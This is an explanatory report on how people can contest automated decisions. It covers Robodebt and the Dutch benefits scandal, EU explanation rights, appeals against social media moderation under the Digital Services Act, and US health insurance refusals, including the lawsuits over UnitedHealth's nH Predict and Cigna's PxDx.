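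The GDPR does not apply to Australian benefits, but Robodebt is close to the kind of case that Article 22 describes, since software could raise a debt without anyone reading the file. Human review would have helped the student only if the reviewer had to find out what the student actually earned each fortnight. A reviewer who checked only that the software had divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly would have confirmed the debt, much as a lender verifies a disputed loan by checking only its own records. The tribunal's members did examine the facts, and people who reached them often won, but most people never got that far.

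Article 22 would have done less for Dutch parents, even if it had been in force throughout, because the model only selected files and a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A parent might argue the same about a risk score, but the tax service would answer that the score led to a check, not a refusal. Parents already had human reviewers, but those reviewers did not tell them what was missing or apply a proportionate rule.

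### Explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Under the Act, the right applies from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether people can rely on the right before then.

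An honest explanation would have helped Robodebt's targets a great deal, because the debt notices did not show how the department had calculated the amount. One sentence explaining that it had spread a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights would have shown the student exactly what was wrong. Yet Article 86 might not have covered her even in Europe. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, such as dividing by 26, so the duty to explain can apply to sophisticated systems but not to the crudest ones.

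The Dutch model learned from data, so it would probably have counted as AI. An explanation that mentioned nationality would have given parents grounds for a discrimination complaint years earlier. Parents would also have learned which documents the tax service wanted, if "the main elements of the decision" covers that. But a right that people must invoke is of little use if they do not know there is something to ask about. *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues, describes how Amsterdam put 125 children and young people on a crime-prevention list with the help of a risk model. When parents asked why, the city advised its staff not to mention the word "algorithm" or the model's name.

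Asking for information also takes work. In another study that Crooks and colleagues describe, 47 people kept diaries in 2020 while they tried to find out what information social media platforms had about them. One corresponded for months and felt no nearer to an answer. Australia will soon rely on an even weaker kind of notice. From 10 December 2026, agencies and many companies must describe how they use personal information in automated decisions in their privacy policies, which few people read.

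### Testing the decision

People may still be unable to show that a decision is wrong after receiving an explanation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that they should also be able to rerun the decision with altered inputs to see whether the result changes. They could do this before going to court or hiring a lawyer, and the organisation would not have to reveal how its software works.

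The student could have changed one input, her period of employment, from the whole year to January through June, and her debt would have fallen from A$6,435 to nothing. She would still have had to prove when she started work, but a contract or a letter from her employer might have been enough, and she could have stopped looking for other evidence. An official reading the result would also have seen that the debt depended entirely on an assumption about dates.

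A parent in the Netherlands could have tested the model by changing her nationality and leaving everything else the same. If officials checked every application above 0.80 and her score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, the test would show that her nationality had caused the check. If her score fell from 0.95 to 0.87, officials would have checked her anyway, but the test would still show that her nationality had raised her score. This would have exposed the discrimination more directly than an explanation written by the tax service. It would not have reduced her repayment, because the all-or-nothing rule applied to every parent whatever their nationality.

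Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 19 countries about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, people who had no access to evidence about the system won one case in 11, while people with at least partial access won 101 out of 109. Stewart warns that this almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not show that access causes success. Stewart's way of classifying doubtful cases adds to the problem. A claimant who could make a specific, testable allegation counted as having partial access, and one with only a general complaint counted as having none. This rule alone would tend to put stronger cases in the partial-access group.

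Repeated tests could also teach dishonest applicants which answers avoid a check. Stewart would let licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk fields, which would reduce this danger but require people to find a representative. People who missed the original letter would not run a test at all. An inspector could test the system on everyone's behalf by changing the nationality on thousands of old applications and comparing the scores. Similarly, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for unfairness and bias as well as technical faults.

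Shifting the work to the department would have helped the student more than any of these rights. If the department had been required to get pay records from her employer before claiming a debt, as its officers had done until 2015, she would never have received the letter. The Royal Commission also recommended that Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, should generally not collect a debt while the person is disputing it. Under Robodebt, the department could already be taking money out of people's benefits while they were still looking for payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

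## Appealing against social media moderation

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally tell the user why, whereas Dutch parents could spend years trying to find out which document the tax service wanted. The user can contest the decision with the platform, with an outside body and in court. These rules have applied since February 2024 to all but small companies.

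### From suspension to court

Suppose Instagram suspends the account that Nadia, a baker in Lyon, uses to sell her cakes. Instagram must tell her which rule she allegedly broke, the facts behind the decision, whether it used software to make that decision, and how she can appeal. She has at least six months to complain to Instagram, free of charge. Instagram may not use software alone to decide her complaint, and it must lift the suspension if she gives good enough grounds.

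In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), officials objected that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The appeal forms seemed to have no place for an explanation or evidence. Meta has since promised to simplify both reporting and appeals. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the promise became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and the company has four months to keep it.

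Nadia can go to an outside dispute body if Instagram turns her down or she would rather not wait for its answer. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven that national regulators have certified, all currently free to users. She has to open another account, fill in another form and supply enough detail for Instagram to find the decision she is disputing. The body normally has 90 days to rule. Instagram must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the ruling.

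Nadia also has to choose the right outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Instagram, doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or illegal content. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September for disputes about illegal content. She therefore needs to know whether Instagram accused her of breaking the law or only its own rules. It will nearly always be the rules, on which platforms based 99 per cent of their decisions in the first half of 2025. If a hacker used her account to post scams, she may find no outside body willing to help. Hungary's dispute body has rejected such cases because it could not identify a separate decision to contest.

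Nadia can go to court at any point. She would have to set out a legal claim, pay a fee and probably hire a lawyer, and if she wanted compensation she would have to prove her lost sales. But a court can order the platform to act. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the Act by limiting the reach of Danny Mekić's account without properly explaining why.

### What a 30 per cent reversal rate means

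In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed to the platforms against about 165 million moderation decisions. The platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong may differ, because people choose whether to appeal.

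Two platforms can reverse the same share of appeals even if one makes far more mistakes. Suppose that each removes 10,000 posts and decides every appeal correctly. The first removes 500 posts by mistake, and 300 of the users affected appeal, as do 700 of those whose posts were rightly removed. It therefore reverses 300 of 1,000 appeals, or 30 per cent, although only 5 per cent of its removals were mistakes. The second removes 3,000 posts by mistake, and one user in ten appeals, whether or not the removal was justified. It also reverses 300 of 1,000 appeals, although its error rate is six times as high.

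The true error rate could be above 30 per cent if the people with the best cases tend to give up. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a platform may restore a borderline post because that is cheaper than arguing, much as some lenders delete small disputed debts. The 50 million reversals still show that platforms were often unable or unwilling to defend a decision once somebody objected.

Very few people go beyond an internal appeal and take their dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, while users were making about 82 million internal appeals a year, or about 3,400 for every dispute. Many of the disputes came from people who wanted somebody else's post removed.

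### A year of outside appeals

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes in November 2024. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Tech Policy Press (2025) describes as a content moderation "supreme court" that Meta created and funded. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, about 12,400 of the 24,000 disputes submitted were eligible. The other disputes, nearly half the total, received no decision because they fell outside the centre's remit or lacked necessary information. Facebook and Instagram accounted for 82 per cent of the eligible disputes.

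By the end of March the Centre had decided 10,285 disputes. Its staff examined the content in 2,907 of them, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. It decided the other 7,378 in the user's favour by default, because the platform had not sent the content.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after review | Overturn rate | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
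| An account back | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| A post back | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Someone else's post removed | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All disputes | about 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

(The number of accounts decided by default is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total, and includes a few pages and groups.)

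Reviewers outside the platforms overturned 59 per cent of the moderation decisions whose content they examined. Counting default decisions as wins for users would raise the rate to 88 per cent, but those decisions do not show who was right. Wins after a review made up only 17 per cent of all decisions. The reviewed cases were also selected twice, because users chose to bring the disputes and platforms supplied the content in many of them. The 59 per cent would understate platforms' mistakes if they mostly sent cases they expected to win, and could be too high or too low if they sent whatever was easiest to find.

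Decisions took 65 days on average, ranging from two weeks to three months. The form may have taken Nadia half an hour, but if her account brings in €300 a week, a 65-day wait costs her about €2,800, even if she wins and Instagram restores the account.

### Winning by default

After accepting a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content and waits 30 days. If the disputed post is still online, reviewers can open the link and judge it. They can't do that with a removed post or a suspended account. This largely explains why, as the table shows, people complaining about somebody else's post usually got a real review, while people who had lost an account almost never did.

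When a user disputes an account suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. The Centre reports that platforms often say they cannot find it, even when the user has supplied everything the platforms had agreed was necessary. Sometimes they send only the short biography from the user's profile. Some platforms argue that the Digital Services Act does not cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the Centre rejects this argument. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes.

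A suspension may not always involve an offending post. Most of the suspended users had allegedly broken rules about accounts themselves. A platform that closes an account because it looks fake, or because software classified the owner as a child, might have to send other evidence. But it must have had some reason for the suspension, and nobody outside the company can check the decision without that information.

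Part of the problem may be technical. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from beginning to end. A YouTube spokesperson gave a different reason in October 2025, saying that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (*YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*). YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, but it has not changed much so far. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

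If Nadia wins by default, the Centre decides in her favour without ruling on whether the suspension was wrong. Instagram doesn't have to follow the decision, which contains no reasoning for it to respond to. The Centre often does not learn what the platform did next.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, keeps better records. Eder and colleagues report that the platforms' final handling of its cases matched its recommendations 64.9 per cent of the time, with nearly 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta. These matches include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so users got what they wanted less often, 69 per cent of the time at TikTok and less than 7 per cent at Meta. At the Meta rate, Nadia would have less than one chance in 14 of getting her account back. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in pressing platforms to cooperate,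 but that would hardly explain such a large gap between two companies dealing with the same body.

Outside appeals sometimes work. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre overturned the decision, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. Filing a dispute can also prompt a platform to reconsider. In 35.8 per cent of completed cases at User Rights, the platform corrected its decision early on, though the share was more than half for one platform and about 2 per cent for another.

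The Centre's caseload has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, and an overturn rate of 74 per cent among those the Centre could review. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes from April, and in the earlier report the Centre had overturned 80 per cent of decisions to leave suspected scams online. The growing share of scam disputes could therefore explain much of the rise in the overturn rate, which does not necessarily mean that moderation became worse.

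How dispute bodies earn money may also matter. Platforms pay them for each case, whether the platform wins or loses, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. They call for research into how serious the problem is. Charging someone like Nadia would be a poor remedy, because free appeals are a large part of the system's value to her. A regulator could instead check a sample of each body's decisions.

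### Making appeals harder on purpose

Reddit leaves most moderation to the volunteers who run its communities. Moderators banned users 4.9 million times in 2021, and a banned user can appeal by replying to the ban message. The moderators must then look through the person's history, ask questions and often read insults. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested in a randomised experiment whether asking appellants for more effort would reduce that work without shutting out people who deserved to return. The experiment is the best evidence available for deliberately making appeals take more effort.

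An experiment on ban appeals ran for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. A program randomly assigned each user who appealed against a permanent ban to one of two groups. The appeals process stayed the same for one group. In the other, a bot hid the appeal from the moderators and sent the user a form. It asked them to copy the reason for the ban, explain the rule in their own words, describe what they had done and why, and say how they would behave in future. They also had to pick which of five sample comments the community would allow. A moderator saw the appeal only after the user had finished. The users did not know about the experiment.

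| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Abusive appeals among them | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals the moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals they granted | 48 | 42 |

About 70 per cent of the users who received the form abandoned their appeals, yet moderators granted nearly as many appeals as in the other group. The form also seemed to discourage users with weaker appeals more often. The researchers trained a model on earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal, and users with better predicted prospects were more likely to finish the form. Users who completed it took a median of just under five minutes.

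The system was clearly a success for the moderators, who asked to keep it. It is less clear what happened to sincere people who gave up. Software classified 57 of the 442 first messages as abusive, and 52 of the people who wrote them quit. Another 259 people quit after writing a message that the software did not classify as abusive. Some were surely spammers or had little interest in returning. Others may have been sincere but unable to explain themselves in written English. Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic data and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this happened.

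The number of successful appeals was similar with and without the form, but the groups were too small to show whether the form prevented some of them. The success rate was 11.0 per cent without the form and 9.5 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5.5 percentage points fewer successes with the form to 2.5 points more. At the worst end, the form would have prevented half of the successful appeals.

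The form could also have prevented some appeals from succeeding while helping others to succeed. The moderators said the answers gave them context they could not otherwise get, and they answered 80 per cent of the appeals they saw, up from 60 per cent. Suppose 48 people in the second group would have succeeded without the form. If 15 of them gave up, but the form helped nine others to make a better case, the total would be 42, as observed. The form might still be worthwhile, but 15 people would have lost their place in the community because of it. The total would also be 42 if only six people had given up and the form had helped no one, so the two cases cannot be told apart by counting successful appeals.

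Past decisions are also a flawed guide to who deserved to succeed, because moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to forgive people who apologised and accepted responsibility. The form rewards the same behaviour by asking users what they did wrong and how they will change. Someone banned because a moderator missed a joke has nothing to confess, and may find these questions harder to answer than a guilty person does. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who finished the form wrote that they did not know why they had lost access, so the researchers added the instruction to copy the reason from the ban message.

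If 30 per cent of appellants spend five minutes on the form, the average time burden is only a minute and a half per person. It matters more how many of the people who gave up had a good case. The researchers could have estimated this by asking moderators to judge a random sample of the 311 abandoned appeals as they would have without the form.

The banned users in the experiment also lost fairly little. Someone banned from r/pics can still look at the pictures and use the rest of Reddit. Atreja and colleagues expect more people to finish such a form where a ban shuts them out completely. That seems likely, but each sincere person who gave up would also lose more. A five-minute form may be fair when it spares unpaid volunteers hundreds of hopeless or abusive messages. A company with paid reviewers has a weaker case for requiring one, although Meta's users might have welcomed a form that let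 them explain.

### Whose posts come down

Appealing is more work for people who have to do it repeatedly. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of social media users about posts and accounts that platforms had removed. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than others.

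The three groups in Haimson's study lost different kinds of posts. Conservative participants often described losing posts that contained misinformation, hate speech or offensive material, which platforms had removed in line with their rules. Transgender participants often lost posts about being transgender, or posts that followed the rules but that moderators had treated as sexual. Black participants often lost posts about racism. In Haimson's summary, one Black participant describes an anti-racist post that was removed as hate speech because it mentioned white people negatively. A transgender participant lost a Tumblr selfie showing a flattened, taped chest, although the site's rules allowed it.

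All three groups could therefore feel that platforms were biased against them, but the removals that transgender and Black participants described looked more like mistakes. The researchers also found many cases where the rules gave no clear answer. The study relied on what participants remembered and chose to report, and people seldom describe their own posts as hateful. But conservative participants had no obvious reason to make their posts sound worse than they were, so self-serving descriptions do not easily explain the difference.

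For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. About 13 per cent said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14 per cent believed it had suppressed a post, leaving it up but showing it to few people. Disabled users were more likely to report both, even after the researchers allowed for their posting more on controversial subjects.

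Black users were no more likely than white users to report removals (11 and 12 per cent). Transgender users did not report significantly more either, but there were only 20 of them, too few to rule out a large difference. Straight men reported more removals than straight women, but men also posted more offensive material, which accounted for the difference. Bisexual users reported about twice as many removals as straight users, probably because they posted more on controversial subjects.

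Ungless and colleagues asked people what they had experienced and did not check whether TikTok had applied its rules correctly. Suppression is especially hard to establish, because a dull video may also get few views. They also ran many comparisons without predicting the results, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The survey gives little support to the idea that every marginalised group loses more posts, but it does not contradict Haimson and colleagues' finding about which removals were mistakes.

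Tests of moderation software don't rely on users' memories, because researchers can feed it sentences they have already classified. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. As a result, they blocked harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people and posts that argued against hatred, but missed hateful posts that used coded language. The largest platforms mostly use their own systems, which may do better or worse, but the errors closely resemble what Black participants had described.

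Appeals Centre Europe's figures also suggest that the rules on nudity and hate speech are hard to apply. Of the removals it could review, the Centre overturned 48 per cent of those for adult nudity and sexual activity and 45 per cent of those for hate speech. These figures cover only disputed cases, and the Centre does not break them down by who posted the content.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta has been closing accounts without giving clear reasons, often those of queer and progressive people and organisations, and that critics accuse it of censorship. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. Journalists noticed that case quickly, but most people do not get such attention. Press reports cannot show whether progressive accounts are more likely to be wrongly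 suspended. The dispute system cannot show this either, because fewer than 150 account disputes were decided on their merits in a year.

### Reporting what stays up

People also work to get other people's posts removed. Under the Act, someone who reports illegal content must explain why it is illegal, give its exact location and usually their own name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. Finding the form on Facebook and Instagram used to take 11 to 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has agreed to put it within two clicks and to fill in the name and web address for signed-in users. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), Ströbele Romero welcomes the easier reporting but notes that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved.

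If the platform leaves the post up, the person who reported it can appeal in the same way as Nadia. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and disagreed with 1,006 of them, or 70 per cent. The rate of disagreement was highest for TikTok, at 83 per cent, followed by Instagram at 74, Facebook at 61 and YouTube at 58. For misinformation, the rate was only 31 per cent.

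These rates cover only reports that somebody pursued to the end, and specialists did much of that work. Three organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left online. They know the rules and can choose clear violations, so the platforms probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary reports. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84 per cent of its reviewed cases, most of them about posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. Platforms have less reason to invest in moderators and software for languages with few speakers, which leaves more of the checking to volunteers and charities.

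These organisations gained little by winning their cases. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in those cases but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In March 2026 the non-profit group Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist Instagram comments about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments were still online. Even when a platform complies, the decision comes late, because most people who see a comment about a match do so within a few days.

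This work probably falls more heavily on the people the posts attack. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how often different groups wanted the same comments removed. Asian participants asked for removal 39 per cent of the time, Black participants 35 per cent and Hispanic participants 33 per cent. The difference by sexuality was small, at 33 per cent for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 31 per cent for others. Some groups wanted more removals without finding the comments more toxic, so they may differ in how much they tolerate. The participants judged comments that researchers showed them, and someone who wants a comment removed may still decide that reporting it is a waste of time.

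Easier reporting also helps people who use reports to attack others. Ungless and colleagues cite research on campaigns in which users report sex workers and LGBTQ people to get their accounts suspended. Participants in their survey thought that reports from other users were the most likely reason for TikTok to remove a post that followed the rules. The Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones, but this does little against a hundred people who each send one false report. Each person in such a campaign will soon need only two clicks to reach the reporting form. If the campaign gets Nadia's account closed, she may wait 65 days for a decision that Instagram can ignore.

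## Appealing refused health insurance claims, and letting AI do the paperwork

American health insurers must follow an independent reviewer's decision, whereas Instagram can ignore a ruling in Nadia's favour. But hardly any patients ask for an independent review, and most do not even appeal to the insurer. AI tools can now draft an appeal in minutes, which may change how many patients appeal and how insurers respond.

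### How an insurer refuses care

American insurers can refuse to pay before or after treatment. For many expensive treatments, the doctor must first ask for approval, called prior authorisation. If the insurer refuses, the patient often waits or goes without. For other treatments, the doctor or hospital sends a claim afterwards, and a refusal can leave the patient with a bill.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers took a median of about one day to answer standard authorisation requests in 2025, and suggests that AI and electronic systems are part of the reason for this speed. The legal limit was then two weeks or slightly more. In 2026 it fell to seven days in Medicaid managed care and in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of government-run Medicare. The limit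 for urgent requests is 72 hours.

Software can approve a complete request immediately, compare the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis, or predict how long a patient will need care. Insurers publish little about these systems. One of the few detailed accounts is a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes how the company's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who have left hospital for a nursing facility. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve a stay but not refuse one. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide. A program called nH Predict helps the coordinators anticipate what care a patient will need.

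The government has also begun to use AI in its own Medicare programme, which had seldom required prior authorisation. Since January 2026 it has been testing AI-assisted authorisation in six states for services it considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes.

### Filing an appeal

Suppose Daniel buys his own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal Marketplace, and his insurer refuses to cover a scan of his back, calling it medically unnecessary. He has 180 days to file an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own decision. He has to find the reason in the refusal letter and the rule behind it in his policy. He can get his claim file from the insurer for free. He also needs his medical records, proof of the treatments he has already tried, and a letter from his doctor saying why he needs the scan. The insurer has 30 days to answer if he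 has not yet had the scan, 60 days if he has, and 72 hours if waiting would endanger his health.

If the insurer refuses again, Daniel has four months to request an external review by an independent expert, who normally has 45 days to decide. The review covers disputes about medical judgement but not treatments that his policy plainly excludes. If both stages take the full time, he waits 75 days for the scan, plus the time he spends collecting papers.

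If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. But when an insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing facility, she or her family must ask by noon on the day before coverage ends to get a fast independent review. They may get only two days' notice, so someone recovering from a broken hip may have about a day to read the notice, understand it and telephone the reviewer.

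### What happens to 1,000 refusals

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million fully or partly refused requests in that programme. It also gives older figures for traditional Medicare, the government's own plan. The table converts the figures for all three types of coverage to rates per 1,000 refusals.

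| | Marketplace claims, 2024 | Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | Traditional Medicare requests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refused | 19% | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Of 1,000 refusals: no appeal | 997 | 885 | 936 |
| Appeals | 3 | 115 | 64 |
| Appeals won, fully or partly | 1 | 93 | 18 |
| Appeals lost | 2 | 22 | 46 |

(The Marketplace column uses KFF's counts, by which insurers upheld 63 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed. KFF itself gives 66 per cent.)

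External reviews are rarer still. Marketplace patients requested at least 5,881 in 2024, or about one for every 14,500 refusals. KFF could not calculate how many they won because the government withholds small numbers.

The newest figures cover authorisation requests in 2025 at the largest insurers.

| Type of plan | Standard requests refused | Urgent requests refused | Overturn rate on appeal, standard requests |
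|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

These figures do not show that Medicare Advantage appeals became less successful after 2024, because the older series adds up every insurer's appeals, while the newer one averages the large insurers' percentages, weighted by membership. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate a full set of rates per 1,000 for 2025. No comparable public figures exist for self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself, although these plans cover most insured Americans under 65.

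### How many refusals were mistakes

Of every 1,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage, 115 were appealed, and 93 of those appeals succeeded. As with social media appeals, that success rate may not apply to the 885 refusals that nobody appealed. If it did, appealing them would have overturned another 714. A successful appeal doesn't always prove that the insurer made a mistake, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked the required documents.

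A random sample of refusals is a better guide. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of such a sample, drawn from requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrong. If all 93 successful appeals in the table corrected these mistakes, 37 would remain. If all 93 succeeded only because the doctor sent missing papers, all 130 would remain. Across 4.1 million refusals, between about 150,000 and 530,000 mistakes a year would go uncorrected. The range is rough because it combines a sample from 2019 with appeals from 2024.

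Marketplace refusals are so rarely appealed that even a small error rate would leave many more mistakes uncorrected than corrected. If only 2 per cent of the 997 unappealed refusals were wrong, there would be about 20 uncorrected mistakes for every successful appeal.

However, the Marketplace count includes many refusals that patients do not need to appeal. Administrative problems, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, account for 25 per cent of the reasons insurers give, and medical necessity for only 5 per cent. Insurers label another 36 per cent "other". KFF explains that if a hospital corrects a mistake by filing a new claim, the original still counts as refused even if the insurer pays the new one. Some of the 997 patients therefore lost nothing, but the data do not show how many.

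### Who appeals

In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed that they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent were unsure. The share who knew of this right was 58 per cent among people with Medicare, 45 per cent with Medicaid and 34 per cent with Marketplace plans. This is consistent with the higher appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, but doctors also have more reason to help with those appeals because the patient is still waiting for treatment.

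Insurers supply the federal counts as totals, which do not show appellants' income, education, race or health. In a 2024 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, people who had not challenged a medical bill they thought was wrong most often said they did not know they could. This reason was particularly common among younger people and those on low incomes. In a 2024 study, Alex Hoagland and colleagues found that insurers refused preventive care claims more often for low-income, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. The people who most need to appeal may therefore be less likely to know they can, although neither study measured how often each group appealed when refused treatment.

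### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors.

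Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also corrects a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure is the lawsuit's estimate of the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and by the same account only about 0.2 per cent of refused patients appealed. That is two patients in every 1,000, so the figure is almost no evidence of how many of the other 998 were wrongly refused.

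UnitedHealth Group replies that nH Predict is a planning tool and that a doctor reviews each patient's records before refusing coverage. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the medical news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted. A coordinator with such a target cannot refuse coverage, but might send a case to a doctor as soon as the predicted days run out. The prediction would then influence who faces a refusal, even if a doctor makes every decision.

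The court has not yet ruled on any of this. The surviving case is mainly a contract claim, because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save. It did not have to hand over the source code, data or rules. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding does not separate the program's effect from that of naviHealth's other changes, or show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

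Even the patients' lawyers will have waited years for an answer. In August 2026, they were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives them until 31 December to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

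The case against Cigna concerns claims for treatment that patients had already received. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system is meant to find treatments that do not match the diagnosis. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients allege that Cigna's doctors used it to refuse thousands of claims at once without a meaningful review. Potter puts the alleged speed at about one claim a second. Cigna (2025) denies that any of its decisions on the patients' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits, and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

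In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he accepted Cigna's argument that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx, after a company doctor gave evidence about their claims. A refusal letter need not disclose whether software played any part in the decision, so a patient may have to sue to find out. By 12 August 2026, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) had left only two named patients in the case. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, reports that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

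Several states now require a human to make the decision to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only doctors and other qualified clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025, and Arizona has required a medical director to review each one individually since July 2026. These laws generally do not cover self-funded employer plans or Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs. KFF adds that the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI. The laws may also change little at UnitedHealth or Cigna, since both say that their doctors already make the refusals. The lawsuits are largely about how closely those doctors review claims, and requiring a doctor's decision does not guarantee that the doctor reads the file.

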